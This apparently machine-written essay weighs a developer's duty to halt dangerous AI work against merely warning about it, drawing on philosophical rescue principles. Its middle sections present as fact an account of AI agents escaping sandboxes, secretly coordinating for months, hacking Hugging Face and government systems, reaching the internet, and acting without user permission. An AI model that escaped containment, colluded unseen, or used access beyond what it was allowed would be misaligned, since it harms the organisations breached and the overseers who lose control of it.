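# When harm prevention demands halting a dangerous AI system rather than warning about it

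## Warning about a danger and stopping it

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the leaders of its rival OpenAI, called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, should exceed human capability. Both companies kept building AI. Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

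Announcements of this kind combine a warning with a halt. A warning tells others about a danger so that they can act on it. In a halt, whoever controls a dangerous activity stops all or part of it, temporarily or permanently. Most people who worry about AI can only warn, but a developer can also halt the work because it controls the computers the work runs on.

### Rescue, warning and harm prevention

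Several duties can apply to a person who sees harm coming. The duty to rescue is a duty to save others from serious harm when one can do so without too much risk or sacrifice. It typically concerns someone already in danger, and it can fall on a passer-by who did nothing to cause the danger. The more specific duty to warn is a duty to tell people about a danger clearly and early enough for them to use the information.

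The duty of harm prevention is the duty to take reasonable steps so that a harm does not occur. It is wider than a duty to warn or a duty to halt, since it leaves the choice of means open and can apply long before anyone is in danger. Sometimes another means, such as a fence or a vaccine, works better than warning or halting.

A person fulfills a duty to warn by giving a proper warning, even if everybody ignores it, but a duty to prevent harm requires them to keep acting while any reasonable step remains. Someone who takes every reasonable step has met the duty to prevent harm even if the harm still happens. Whether a step is reasonable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, how burdensome the step would be, and how much difference it would make.

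An everyday case shows the difference between warning about a danger and stopping it. A driver is travelling through a town at 50 kilometres an hour when a pedestrian 40 metres ahead steps off the kerb, looking the other way. The road is dry, nobody is close behind, and the driver has room to stop. The driver sounds the horn but does not slow down.

The driver has warned the pedestrian, and few people would think that enough. Most would still object if the pedestrian jumped clear, because the driver left to luck and to someone else's reflexes what a foot on the brake would have settled. (It matters too that the danger is the driver's own car, a fact with a moral weight of its own.)

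### How each means works

Braking removes the danger itself. Once the car has stopped, the pedestrian is safe whether or not they look up.

The horn prevents harm only if the pedestrian responds to it. At 50 kilometres an hour the car covers about 14 metres a second, which leaves the pedestrian a little under three seconds to hear the horn, believe that it signals a real danger to them, and get out of the way. Someone wearing headphones may not hear it. Someone on a street where drivers honk all day may not believe it. Someone on crutches may do both and still be in the road when the car arrives.

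Because a warning needs all of these to hold, its chance of working is a product:

P(warning works) = P(hears) × P(believes, if they hear) × P(can respond, if they believe)

If each factor is 0.9, the warning works about 73 times in 100. If the last factor drops to 0.5, it works about 40 times in 100. These numbers are only illustrative, but the product can never exceed its smallest factor, so making a warning louder doesn't help someone who cannot move.

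Public warnings about AI go through the same steps. In September 2026, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of lost control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also wrote that Anthropic's efforts to inform the public had brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to a company's own advantage). This is trouble at the second step, because people hear the warning but doubt the motive. Audiences also differ greatly in how well they can respond. A hospital's security staff can patch their software after learning that a new model is good at finding flaws, but a reader who learns that developers might lose control of their systems has no obvious way to avoid the danger and can mostly only press a government to act.

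Halting has weaknesses too. Brakes slip on ice, and a sudden stop can cause a crash behind. A driver's brake also does nothing about the car in the next lane, whereas the horn might alert the pedestrian to both cars. If the brakes have failed, the driver should sound the horn because no other option is left. A warning is therefore not inherently inferior, but it is a problem when the person giving it could have halted with acceptable downsides and a halt would have made a difference.

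It is possible to warn about a danger and stop it at the same time. A driver can brake and sound the horn together, and often should, since the horn helps while the car is still slowing. Amodei's November essay did both by combining a delay at Anthropic with a public case for new laws.

AI development differs from the driver's situation in important ways. The driver can see the pedestrian, while a developer is estimating risks that may never come about. Braking delays the driver by a few seconds, but Anthropic loses six weeks in a field where, as Amodei wrote in the essay, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also isn't the only company developing AI, whereas the simple case has only one driver. Because that case leaves out these complications, they can be added one at a time to see whether any of them changes the driver's obligation.

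### Where a halt can come in the making of an AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Making and using one involves several stages, which overlap in practice, and a company can stop something different at each stage.

The first is pretraining. The model starts as a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, that encode nothing useful yet. The training program feeds it enormous amounts of text and other data. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment, and the program adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment more probable. A company can postpone, shrink, or interrupt this run. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, so they can resume an interrupted run from one of them.

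Anthropic's delay of a training run is a pause in the ordinary sense, a halt meant to end once a stated time has passed or a condition is met. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the run would move from November to January, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with safety progress by then. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of the essay that gives the delay's main purposes, which are better security around the model's weights and better alignment, meaning getting an AI system to act as people intend. When Amodei rejects "pausing", he means a pause in AI development as a whole, so he can consistently pause a single training run.

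Reinforcement learning takes a pretrained model, which is good at continuing text, and makes it good at tasks. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a program or finding information on the web, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Many of these tasks take many steps and involve real software tools, so developers confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the outside. A model that gets out can do damage while it is still in training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent (a model acting on its own over many steps) escaped in this way. A company can also intervene without ending a run, by cutting the model's access to tools or dropping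 a category of tasks.

Evaluators test what the model can do, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether it misbehaves when it has the chance. The results are often the reason for halting another activity. Sometimes the testing itself needs to be halted, since some tests give a capable model the tools that would make it dangerous outside the test.

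OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets safeguard requirements for two levels of capability. A model at the "High" level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it has no plan to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI paused frontier training that month, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

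Outsiders can easily overlook internal use, because a company can put a new model to work on its own code and research before any customer sees it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems in heavy use inside a developer might manipulate the training of their successors, or the evidence used to judge whether those successors are safe. A waiting period is one kind of halt aimed at this stage. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic would try leaving 14 days between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable.

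Under the policy, Anthropic also commits to publishing a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks, related to sabotage by misaligned systems and the automation of research, well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Publication tells outsiders about the danger but does not by itself take the model out of use, whereas the 14-day wait keeps the model away from one kind of work, whether or not anyone outside knows about it.

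The last stage is release. A company can withhold deployment, which means not releasing a trained model to users. It can also release the model only to a few vetted customers, or to everyone with some uses blocked. After release, the company can withdraw a system already in use, as long as the model runs on computers the company controls and customers reach it over the internet. Withdrawal no longer works if the company has published the weights for download or a thief has copied them, because nobody can recall every copy.

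Withholding deployment keeps a dangerous model from the public, but someone could still steal the weights, and the company's own staff may be using the model every day. Halting before pretraining avoids both risks, but it means acting on much weaker evidence, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The evidence is most complete by the time of release, but some of the dangers have already been present for months by then.

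### Who can order a halt

An engineer may be able to stop a training run with a few keystrokes, but much more senior people have the authority to decide whether to do so. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting development or deployment plans. They then report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

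The two officers cannot go ahead by themselves if a decision to proceed depends heavily on what Anthropic calls a marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic still listed this version of the policy, dated July, as current on 2 December 2026.

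At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the leadership also briefs that committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these rules may change.

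At both companies, then, the people who publish the warnings are among those who can order a halt. Amodei signs the essays and shares the final say on training and release, and Altman is in much the same position.

### What the power to halt puts in question

Honking was not enough because the driver had a brake, which was easy to use and far more reliable. With AI, each of those points is open to dispute. A halt by one company may be costly, and its effect on the overall danger is uncertain. A warning that moves a government to regulate every developer could in principle prevent more harm than one company's pause.

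A driver who sounds the horn and keeps driving might think that some of the responsibility passes to the pedestrian, who now knows about the car and can choose to move. Whether that is right depends on what the pedestrian can actually do with the knowledge. Anthropic faces a similar question. When the company justifies moving forward partly by a marginal risk analysis, and judges the risk from the industry's systems to be high, its report must also describe the steps it took to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. Anthropic does not claim that these steps make the decision right, but it describes them in the document that explains why it is proceeding, so readers have to decide what bearing they have on that decision.

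Having the power to halt a danger changes what one owes. A passenger who sees the pedestrian and shouts may have done all that anyone could ask, but for the driver, shouting is a poor substitute for braking. Developers do not deny that they can stop. Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He accepts, then, that some findings would oblige Anthropic to do more than warn. He and his critics disagree about which findings those are, and about how much a developer must do while it is still unsure.

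## What AI developers halted in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work for safety reasons at least five times. OpenAI had never done so before, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Until then, the two companies had mostly just promised to halt work under certain conditions.

| Announced | What the company halted | How long | What continued |
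|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| 1 September | Anthropic: some cybersecurity tests and riskier training tasks for unreleased models | Up to several weeks, longer for some tasks | Less risky training, products |
| 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until 1 October | ChatGPT and services for software developers |
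| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date | Other product launches |
| 30 November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Other AI development |

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment during an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four services that OpenAI has not named. OpenAI staff later said the agents had been working together for months beforehand, apparently without anyone at the company noticing.

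Immediately after the attack, OpenAI barred its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work item by item to decide what could restart. In the weeks that followed, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. Deactivating this model, whose name is not public, was arguably the most complete halt of the year.

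The attack was only part of the reason for the two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August. On 7 August, the company had said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a different model that was not involved in the attack. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's policy required it to slow development in that situation. When it announced the two-week pause, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

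Most of OpenAI's work continued, and the company stressed in its newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". Much of the paused work could restart once engineers had moved it into better isolated computing environments, a condition that is fairly easy to check. The condition for the largest run was harder to check. OpenAI wanted smaller runs to validate its safeguards and provide more evidence of alignment, but it did not say how much evidence would be enough. It judged both conditions itself and said only that it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed.

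OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

On 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed and confirmed that it had reached the Critical level, less than four weeks after OpenAI first said it could not rule this out. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features.

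Within about a week, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computers. The company froze new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro subscription to preserve capacity for existing customers (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Developers can evidently stop profitable activities at short notice for ordinary business reasons too.

### Anthropic's partial pause

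On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it, like OpenAI, had been pausing work. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

Its reason was a set of three incidents, disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed what the company had stopped:

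- cybersecurity tests of unreleased models by outside evaluators
- its own in-house tests of such models, briefly
- the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for these models, for several weeks. An environment here is a task together with the software in which the model attempts it.

By September, most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments stayed off until staff had reviewed them by hand or updated the tools that monitor them. Anthropic said it had used the time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

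Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, and its product teams paused developing new features. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of that move to April, so it cannot have been purely a response to the July disclosures. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their old jobs. This condition is unusual because it keeps engineers from product work until the security work is done, regardless of any model's test results.

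The company arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review the incidents independently. Most of the training restarted before METR's review, so the review could not have been a check on that decision. Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

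### The September halt

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached the public internet, which it was supposed to have no access to. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reproduces the company's statement. This was the broadest halt of the year, but customers would barely have noticed it, because ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models kept running, as the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI also released new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week of the announcement.

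OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its controls and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a less specific statement from the company, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again.

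OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the incident and six days after the announcement. From then on, it barred internet access for frontier training. It decided not to restart the run in which the incident had happened and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model on task.

The public learned of the restart only on 23 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. For three weeks, OpenAI's announcements had given no sign that the pause was over. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Outside testers are expected to find flaws, and these may have been minor. But OpenAI had already concluded that it was safe to resume, and their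 findings show why a developer's own confidence is a weak condition for restarting.

### The cancelled release

On 28 September, with the pause still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had failed to meet its safety standards in internal testing, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported. In a Wall Street Journal interview that Reece (2026) quotes in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. She said it was also more inclined to proceed with a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

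OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a notice describing these tendencies. Users would then have had to watch the model closely, even though its ability to handle tasks without human help was meant to be one of its main selling points. Many would not have read the notice. Withholding the model protected users whether or not they would have paid attention.

Of the five halts, this one is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. OpenAI named no condition for reconsidering, and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company said simply that the model had fallen short on safety. The sacrifice was limited, though. OpenAI's developer conference went ahead the next day with more than 20 launches promised. By 18 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking a later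 version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the best models available.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but objected that a private company should not make it. The objection also applies to the other halts, because the companies set the conditions for resuming and, as far as they have disclosed, no outside body had to approve any restart. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, had made a similar complaint to Nolan after the summer pauses, asking for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

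### A delay without an incident

After the August pauses, an AI commentator known as Roon urged developers to act "proactively" next time, before anything went badly wrong. Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run comes closest to that. According to ABC News, Amodei said no specific incident or concern prompted the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard of safety.

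The delay affects one stage of one model's development. Apart from this and the 14-day wait before research use, Anthropic continued to develop AI. Amodei called six weeks "substantial". A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. If that is right, a six-week delay in late 2026 gives up roughly as much of this progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

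Anthropic has not published a measure of how much safety progress would justify starting the run in January. Amodei reports that independent evaluators have begun working inside the company, so there is more outside scrutiny than there was in the summer. The evaluators may see the evidence behind the decision. The delay was still in effect in early December, so its full length is unknown.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after the company went public. One day's trading cannot show how the delay affected the price, but it doesn't support the idea that investors automatically punish a developer for slowing down.

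### Stopping quickly and warning late

The incident of 20 September shows how quickly a developer can stop a run when it notices a problem. The journalist 吴 (2026) reports in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, human reviewers stepped in three minutes later, and the company ended the run after two and a half hours.

OpenAI took hours to stop the activity, which was slow by its own standard. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff who receive an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. A "kill switch" failed during the incident, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which may explain some of the delay. The public learned of the incident five days later.

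In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, the trade publication Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In late September, OpenAI apologised for how it had responded to breaches of Australian government systems, according to *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety* (Young, 2026).

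Other warnings also came well after the event. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US federal websites during the summer, in ways serious enough for it to warn the agencies involved. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

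Some of the delay between June and September may reflect the time OpenAI took to discover the Medicare breach, rather than reluctance to disclose it. Before August, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which models used tools. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broad review of what its models had been doing. A company cannot halt a misbehaving agent or warn anyone about it until it notices the misbehavior.

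Once a developer knows about a breach, though, it has less excuse for warning late than for halting late. Stopping a major training run leaves expensive computers idle and disrupts many researchers' work. Telling an agency that someone has entered its systems mostly takes a message to the right person, even if the full investigation takes much longer.

An affected organisation may also have no way to find out about an incident unless the developer warns it. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found the three incidents that led to its partial pause. 北京商报 reported that two of the companies whose systems its models had entered noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Pausing further training could not address what had already happened to those companies, and they needed the warning to check their systems for damage. A developer that halts after an incident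 therefore still has a duty to warn those affected.

### Other developers

In all five halts, one developer stopped while its rivals continued. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the possibility of a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic then made further decisions separately.

When Anthropic disclosed its partial pause in September, Nolan described it as only the second leading lab to reveal that it had paused advanced training. Coverage of the later halts mentions no similar pause at Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or the Chinese developers. But employees of Google DeepMind and Meta were among more than 1,100 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing frontier development if necessary. Other companies could also have paused without announcing it.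 Anthropic had stopped its riskier training for weeks, and resumed most of it, before the public heard anything.

### Whether the halts prevented harm

The halts of 2026 show that leading developers can interrupt training, switch off a model and cancel a planned release while competing hard with each other and serving customers. So far, they have halted parts of their work for days or weeks at a time.

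It is much harder to tell whether the halts made anyone safer, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without them. Some evidence is encouraging. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had cooperated for months without the company's knowledge, whereas in September its monitoring raised an alert within minutes. OpenAI had expanded that monitoring around the time of its summer pause, and it considered the September incident less severe than earlier ones. But the expanded monitoring might have caught the agent just as quickly without a pause.

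Other evidence points the other way. An agent reached the internet about a month after OpenAI announced its stronger safeguards, and outside testers were still finding vulnerabilities in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was less well aligned than its predecessor, even though OpenAI had said in August that it was demanding stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. The tests caught the problem before release, as intended, but the earlier pause had not prevented it.

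The case that halting prevented harm is strongest for the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model could not act without permission on the computers of customers who never received it. How much damage it would have done is unknown, and those customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, which had scored better on alignment but already had Critical cybersecurity capability. The training pauses only delayed the danger if the same weaknesses remained when training resumed, but fixing those weaknesses during a pause can make every later run safer.

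## When a warning is too little help

A developer loses sales if it cancels a release but gives up very little if it publishes a warning and carries on. To judge how far the lost sales excuse only giving a warning, it helps to start with what a bystander must do, someone who can help but did nothing to create the danger. People generally expect more of whoever is causing a danger, so a developer must do at least as much as a bystander.

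### What rescuers owe

Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that it is wrong not to give to effective charities. His argument rests on the principle, restated by the philosopher Theron Pummer in *Risky Giving*, that it is wrong to let something very bad happen if you can prevent it without sacrificing anything that matters nearly as much. In Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a shallow pond by wading in and ruining some clothes.

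T. M. Scanlon's rescue principle, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is less demanding than Singer's. It requires people to prevent something very bad, or to relieve someone's dire plight, when this takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. Singer's principle can require a very large sacrifice to prevent something even worse.

Suppose there is a lifeguard on the far side of the pond. The passer-by could shout, which gives the lifeguard an even chance of arriving in time, or wade in and almost certainly save the child. Both principles require wading in, because shouting leaves the child with a 50% chance of drowning, and the passer-by can remove nearly all of that risk and suffer only wet clothes. Shouting would do some good, but the principles apply to the remaining danger just as they applied to the original one.

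The two principles have different implications if the passer-by would lose a limb in the rescue. Scanlon's principle then requires nothing, and by itself it gives no guidance to someone who goes in anyway and must choose between saving more people and saving fewer.

### One child or two

Joe Horton's paper *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017) is about that choice. In its example, a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, or you can let the building crush your arms and save either one child or both. The injury is the same whether you save one or two.

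Most people would agree that you may do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because you would be leaving the other to die when you could have saved both without any further sacrifice.

The idea predates Horton's paper. In an exchange with Charles Fried, published in *Correspondence* (1979), Derek Parfit considered someone who makes a heroic sacrifice to save one stranger when the same sacrifice would have saved five others. Fried had argued that if nobody could criticise you for saving neither group, nobody could criticise you for choosing one over the other. Parfit replied that this doesn't follow. If saving Fried's life and saving his umbrella would each take a heroic sacrifice, you may decline both, but you can be criticised for saving the umbrella instead of his life.

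Parfit gave a closer match to Horton's case in 1982 and described it again in *Acts and Outcomes* (Parfit 1996). You can make a great sacrifice to save one of a stranger's arms, make the same sacrifice to save both, or do nothing. Parfit wrote that saving only one arm might still be "saintly, or heroic", but that it would also be perverse, and wrong. Doing nothing would remain permissible.

Pummer, in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016), turned this into a general argument about charity. In his central case, one runaway train is heading for one stranger and another for a hundred. You can stop either train, but not both, by sacrificing your arm. He argues that you may keep your arm, but if you give it up, you must save the hundred. This obligation is conditional. You don't have to help, but if you do, you must help in the better way.

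His verdict rests on the general principle that, other things being equal, it is wrong to do something much worse than an alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from you. Many people do not share this view about giving. Pummer asked at least 300 people about the opposite assumption, that anyone who may keep their money may also give it to any charity they like, and he estimates that about half found it plausible.

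In his later book, *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), Pummer treats a sacrifice by the rescuer as something that can remove the requirement to help without removing the reasons to help. This explains why having your arms crushed can excuse staying out of the building but not bringing out one child instead of two, since you lose your arms either way.

### How doing nothing can seem better than doing some good

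Horton noticed an awkward consequence of holding that saving neither child is permissible but saving only one is wrong. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save the other, but not both. It then seems to follow that you ought to save neither, so a child you were willing to save dies because you tried to avoid doing wrong.

Horton argues that your obligation depends on what you are willing to sacrifice. Someone unwilling to lose their arms may do nothing, but someone willing to lose them for one child can't use that loss as a reason not to save both, so they must save both. If they don't, they should at least save one.

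Pummer (2019) raises two difficulties for Horton's view in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that no sacrifice anyone actually makes for others goes beyond duty. The view also requires less of selfish people. If two people stay outside the building and only one was willing to go in, the view implies that only the willing one has acted wrongly.

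Pummer rejects the step from "saving neither is permissible and saving only one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". The step works in some cases. If you may say something nice or say nothing, but may not say something nasty, then you should say nothing if you won't say something nice. But in another of his cases, one button saves a hundred children, and a second saves the same hundred and also stops another child from losing a foot. Pressing either button drops you into a pit of red-hot coals, so you may press neither. Pressing the first is wrong, since the second does more good without harming you more. Yet it would be absurd to tell someone who won't press the second that they must let a hundred children die.

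He concludes that you ought to save both children or neither, but that if you are not going to save both, you may save one or neither. Saving only one is still wrong, but this permission removes the perverse requirement to leave that child in the building.

In *Doing Good and Doing the Best* (2018), Jeff McMahan argues that the duty arises at a different moment, once you have made the sacrifice needed to save one child. Saving the other then requires no further sacrifice, and everyone has a duty to carry out a rescue that requires none. He draws on Shelly Kagan's case of a person who runs into a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. The risk was a good reason to stay outside, but the person has already taken it. On this account, a company whose computers are already idle after a power failure can't cite the cost of stopping work as a reason to leave a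 known flaw unfixed.

In *The All or Nothing Ranking Reversal and the Unity of Morality*, Tucker accepts the awkward result that doing nothing can be a better choice than saving one child. If those are the only options, saving one is better. But if you could also save both, saving one becomes impermissible while doing nothing remains permissible, and Tucker holds that a permissible act is always a better choice than an impermissible alternative. Otherwise people would have to make sense of advice such as "don't do this, but it's the better choice". Tucker's view keeps moral guidance consistent, but it ranks an act that leaves two children dead above one that leaves a child alive. Pummer's answer seems better, because it can condemn saving one child instead of both without steering anybody towards the worst result.

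### Why the puzzle fits warnings badly

Somebody who warns of a danger but won't halt it differs in two important ways from Horton's rescuer who saves only one child, despite the resemblance. Halting a danger usually takes a far greater sacrifice than warning of it, whereas Horton's rescuer makes the same sacrifice whether he saves one child or both. And warning usually takes so little sacrifice that it can't excuse silence, whereas Horton's rescuer is permitted to do nothing.

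The odd result mostly disappears because silence is rarely permissible. Suppose a person ought to halt a danger but has decided not to. They then have a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is what they ought to do given that they will not fulfill their original duty. In Pummer's example, a murderer who is not going to refrain ought at least to kill gently. Similarly, a person who refuses to halt a danger ought at least to warn about it. If halting it would require a sacrifice too great for anyone to demand, the person still has to warn, because warning requires little sacrifice.

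Criticizing people for giving inadequate warnings might lead them to say nothing at all. Pummer considers a similar worry about charity, that donors who hear that their giving is wrong will simply stop. He answers that the bad effects of believing something don't make it false, and he doubts that many donors would react this way. He also suggests that it may be wrong to stop helping merely to avoid the charge of helping badly, when one could have helped well for the same price. The reply is stronger for warnings, because a person who stops giving them helps even less than before and avoids almost no burden by doing so.

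The difference in sacrifice is harder to resolve. Pummer's basic principle applies only when the better act requires no greater sacrifice, so he considers versions in which it requires a slightly, moderately or much greater one. The mildest extension is easy to accept. If you would lose an arm and get a sore throat by saving the hundred strangers, but lose only the arm by saving the one, it still seems wrong to save the one. The driver who saves a few seconds by honking instead of braking is in much the same position. Pummer finds the principle less plausible as the extra sacrifice grows.

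McMahan argues that when helping is optional because of the sacrifice it requires, deciding to do some good can't create a duty to do more good at an even greater sacrifice. This counts against any simple argument that a developer must halt an AI system because it has warned people about it. By warning, the developer has neither made the sacrifice that halting requires nor shown that it is willing to. If the developer must halt the system, that must be because halting would prevent enough additional harm to justify the additional sacrifice.

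### Weighing a halt against a warning

One way to make the comparison is to say that a rescuer must halt, and not just warn, when

(pW − pS) × L > m × C

- pW is the probability of the disaster if the rescuer warns but does not halt.
- pS is the probability of the disaster if the rescuer halts (S stands for "stop").
- L is the number of people the disaster would kill.
- C is what halting would cost the rescuer beyond the cost of warning, expressed as the number of deaths that would be an equally bad loss.
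- m is the number of times more heavily the rescuer may count their own losses than equal losses to other people.

The left side is how many more lives a halt saves on average than a warning does. Pummer notes that his argument works as well for expected good, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, as for good that is certain.

The multiplier m comes from Samuel Scheffler, who proposed in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people may give their own interests extra weight, within limits. If m is 1, rescuers must treat their own losses like anyone else's, and a higher m leaves them freer to refuse. As Pummer points out, Scheffler's view still requires any sacrifice, however large, once enough good is at stake, so anyone who thinks nobody ever has to give up their life for strangers will also want a fixed ceiling on C.

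There is no agreed value for m. Anyone who thinks you may refuse to die on the hot coals to save a hundred children needs m to be at least 100. But that intuition is about a person's own body and life. A company has no body or life to protect, and its losses fall on its owners, staff and customers, mostly as money. It's hard to see why a firm protecting its revenue should have as much freedom as a person protecting their life, so a much lower m seems reasonable for companies.

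### An invented example

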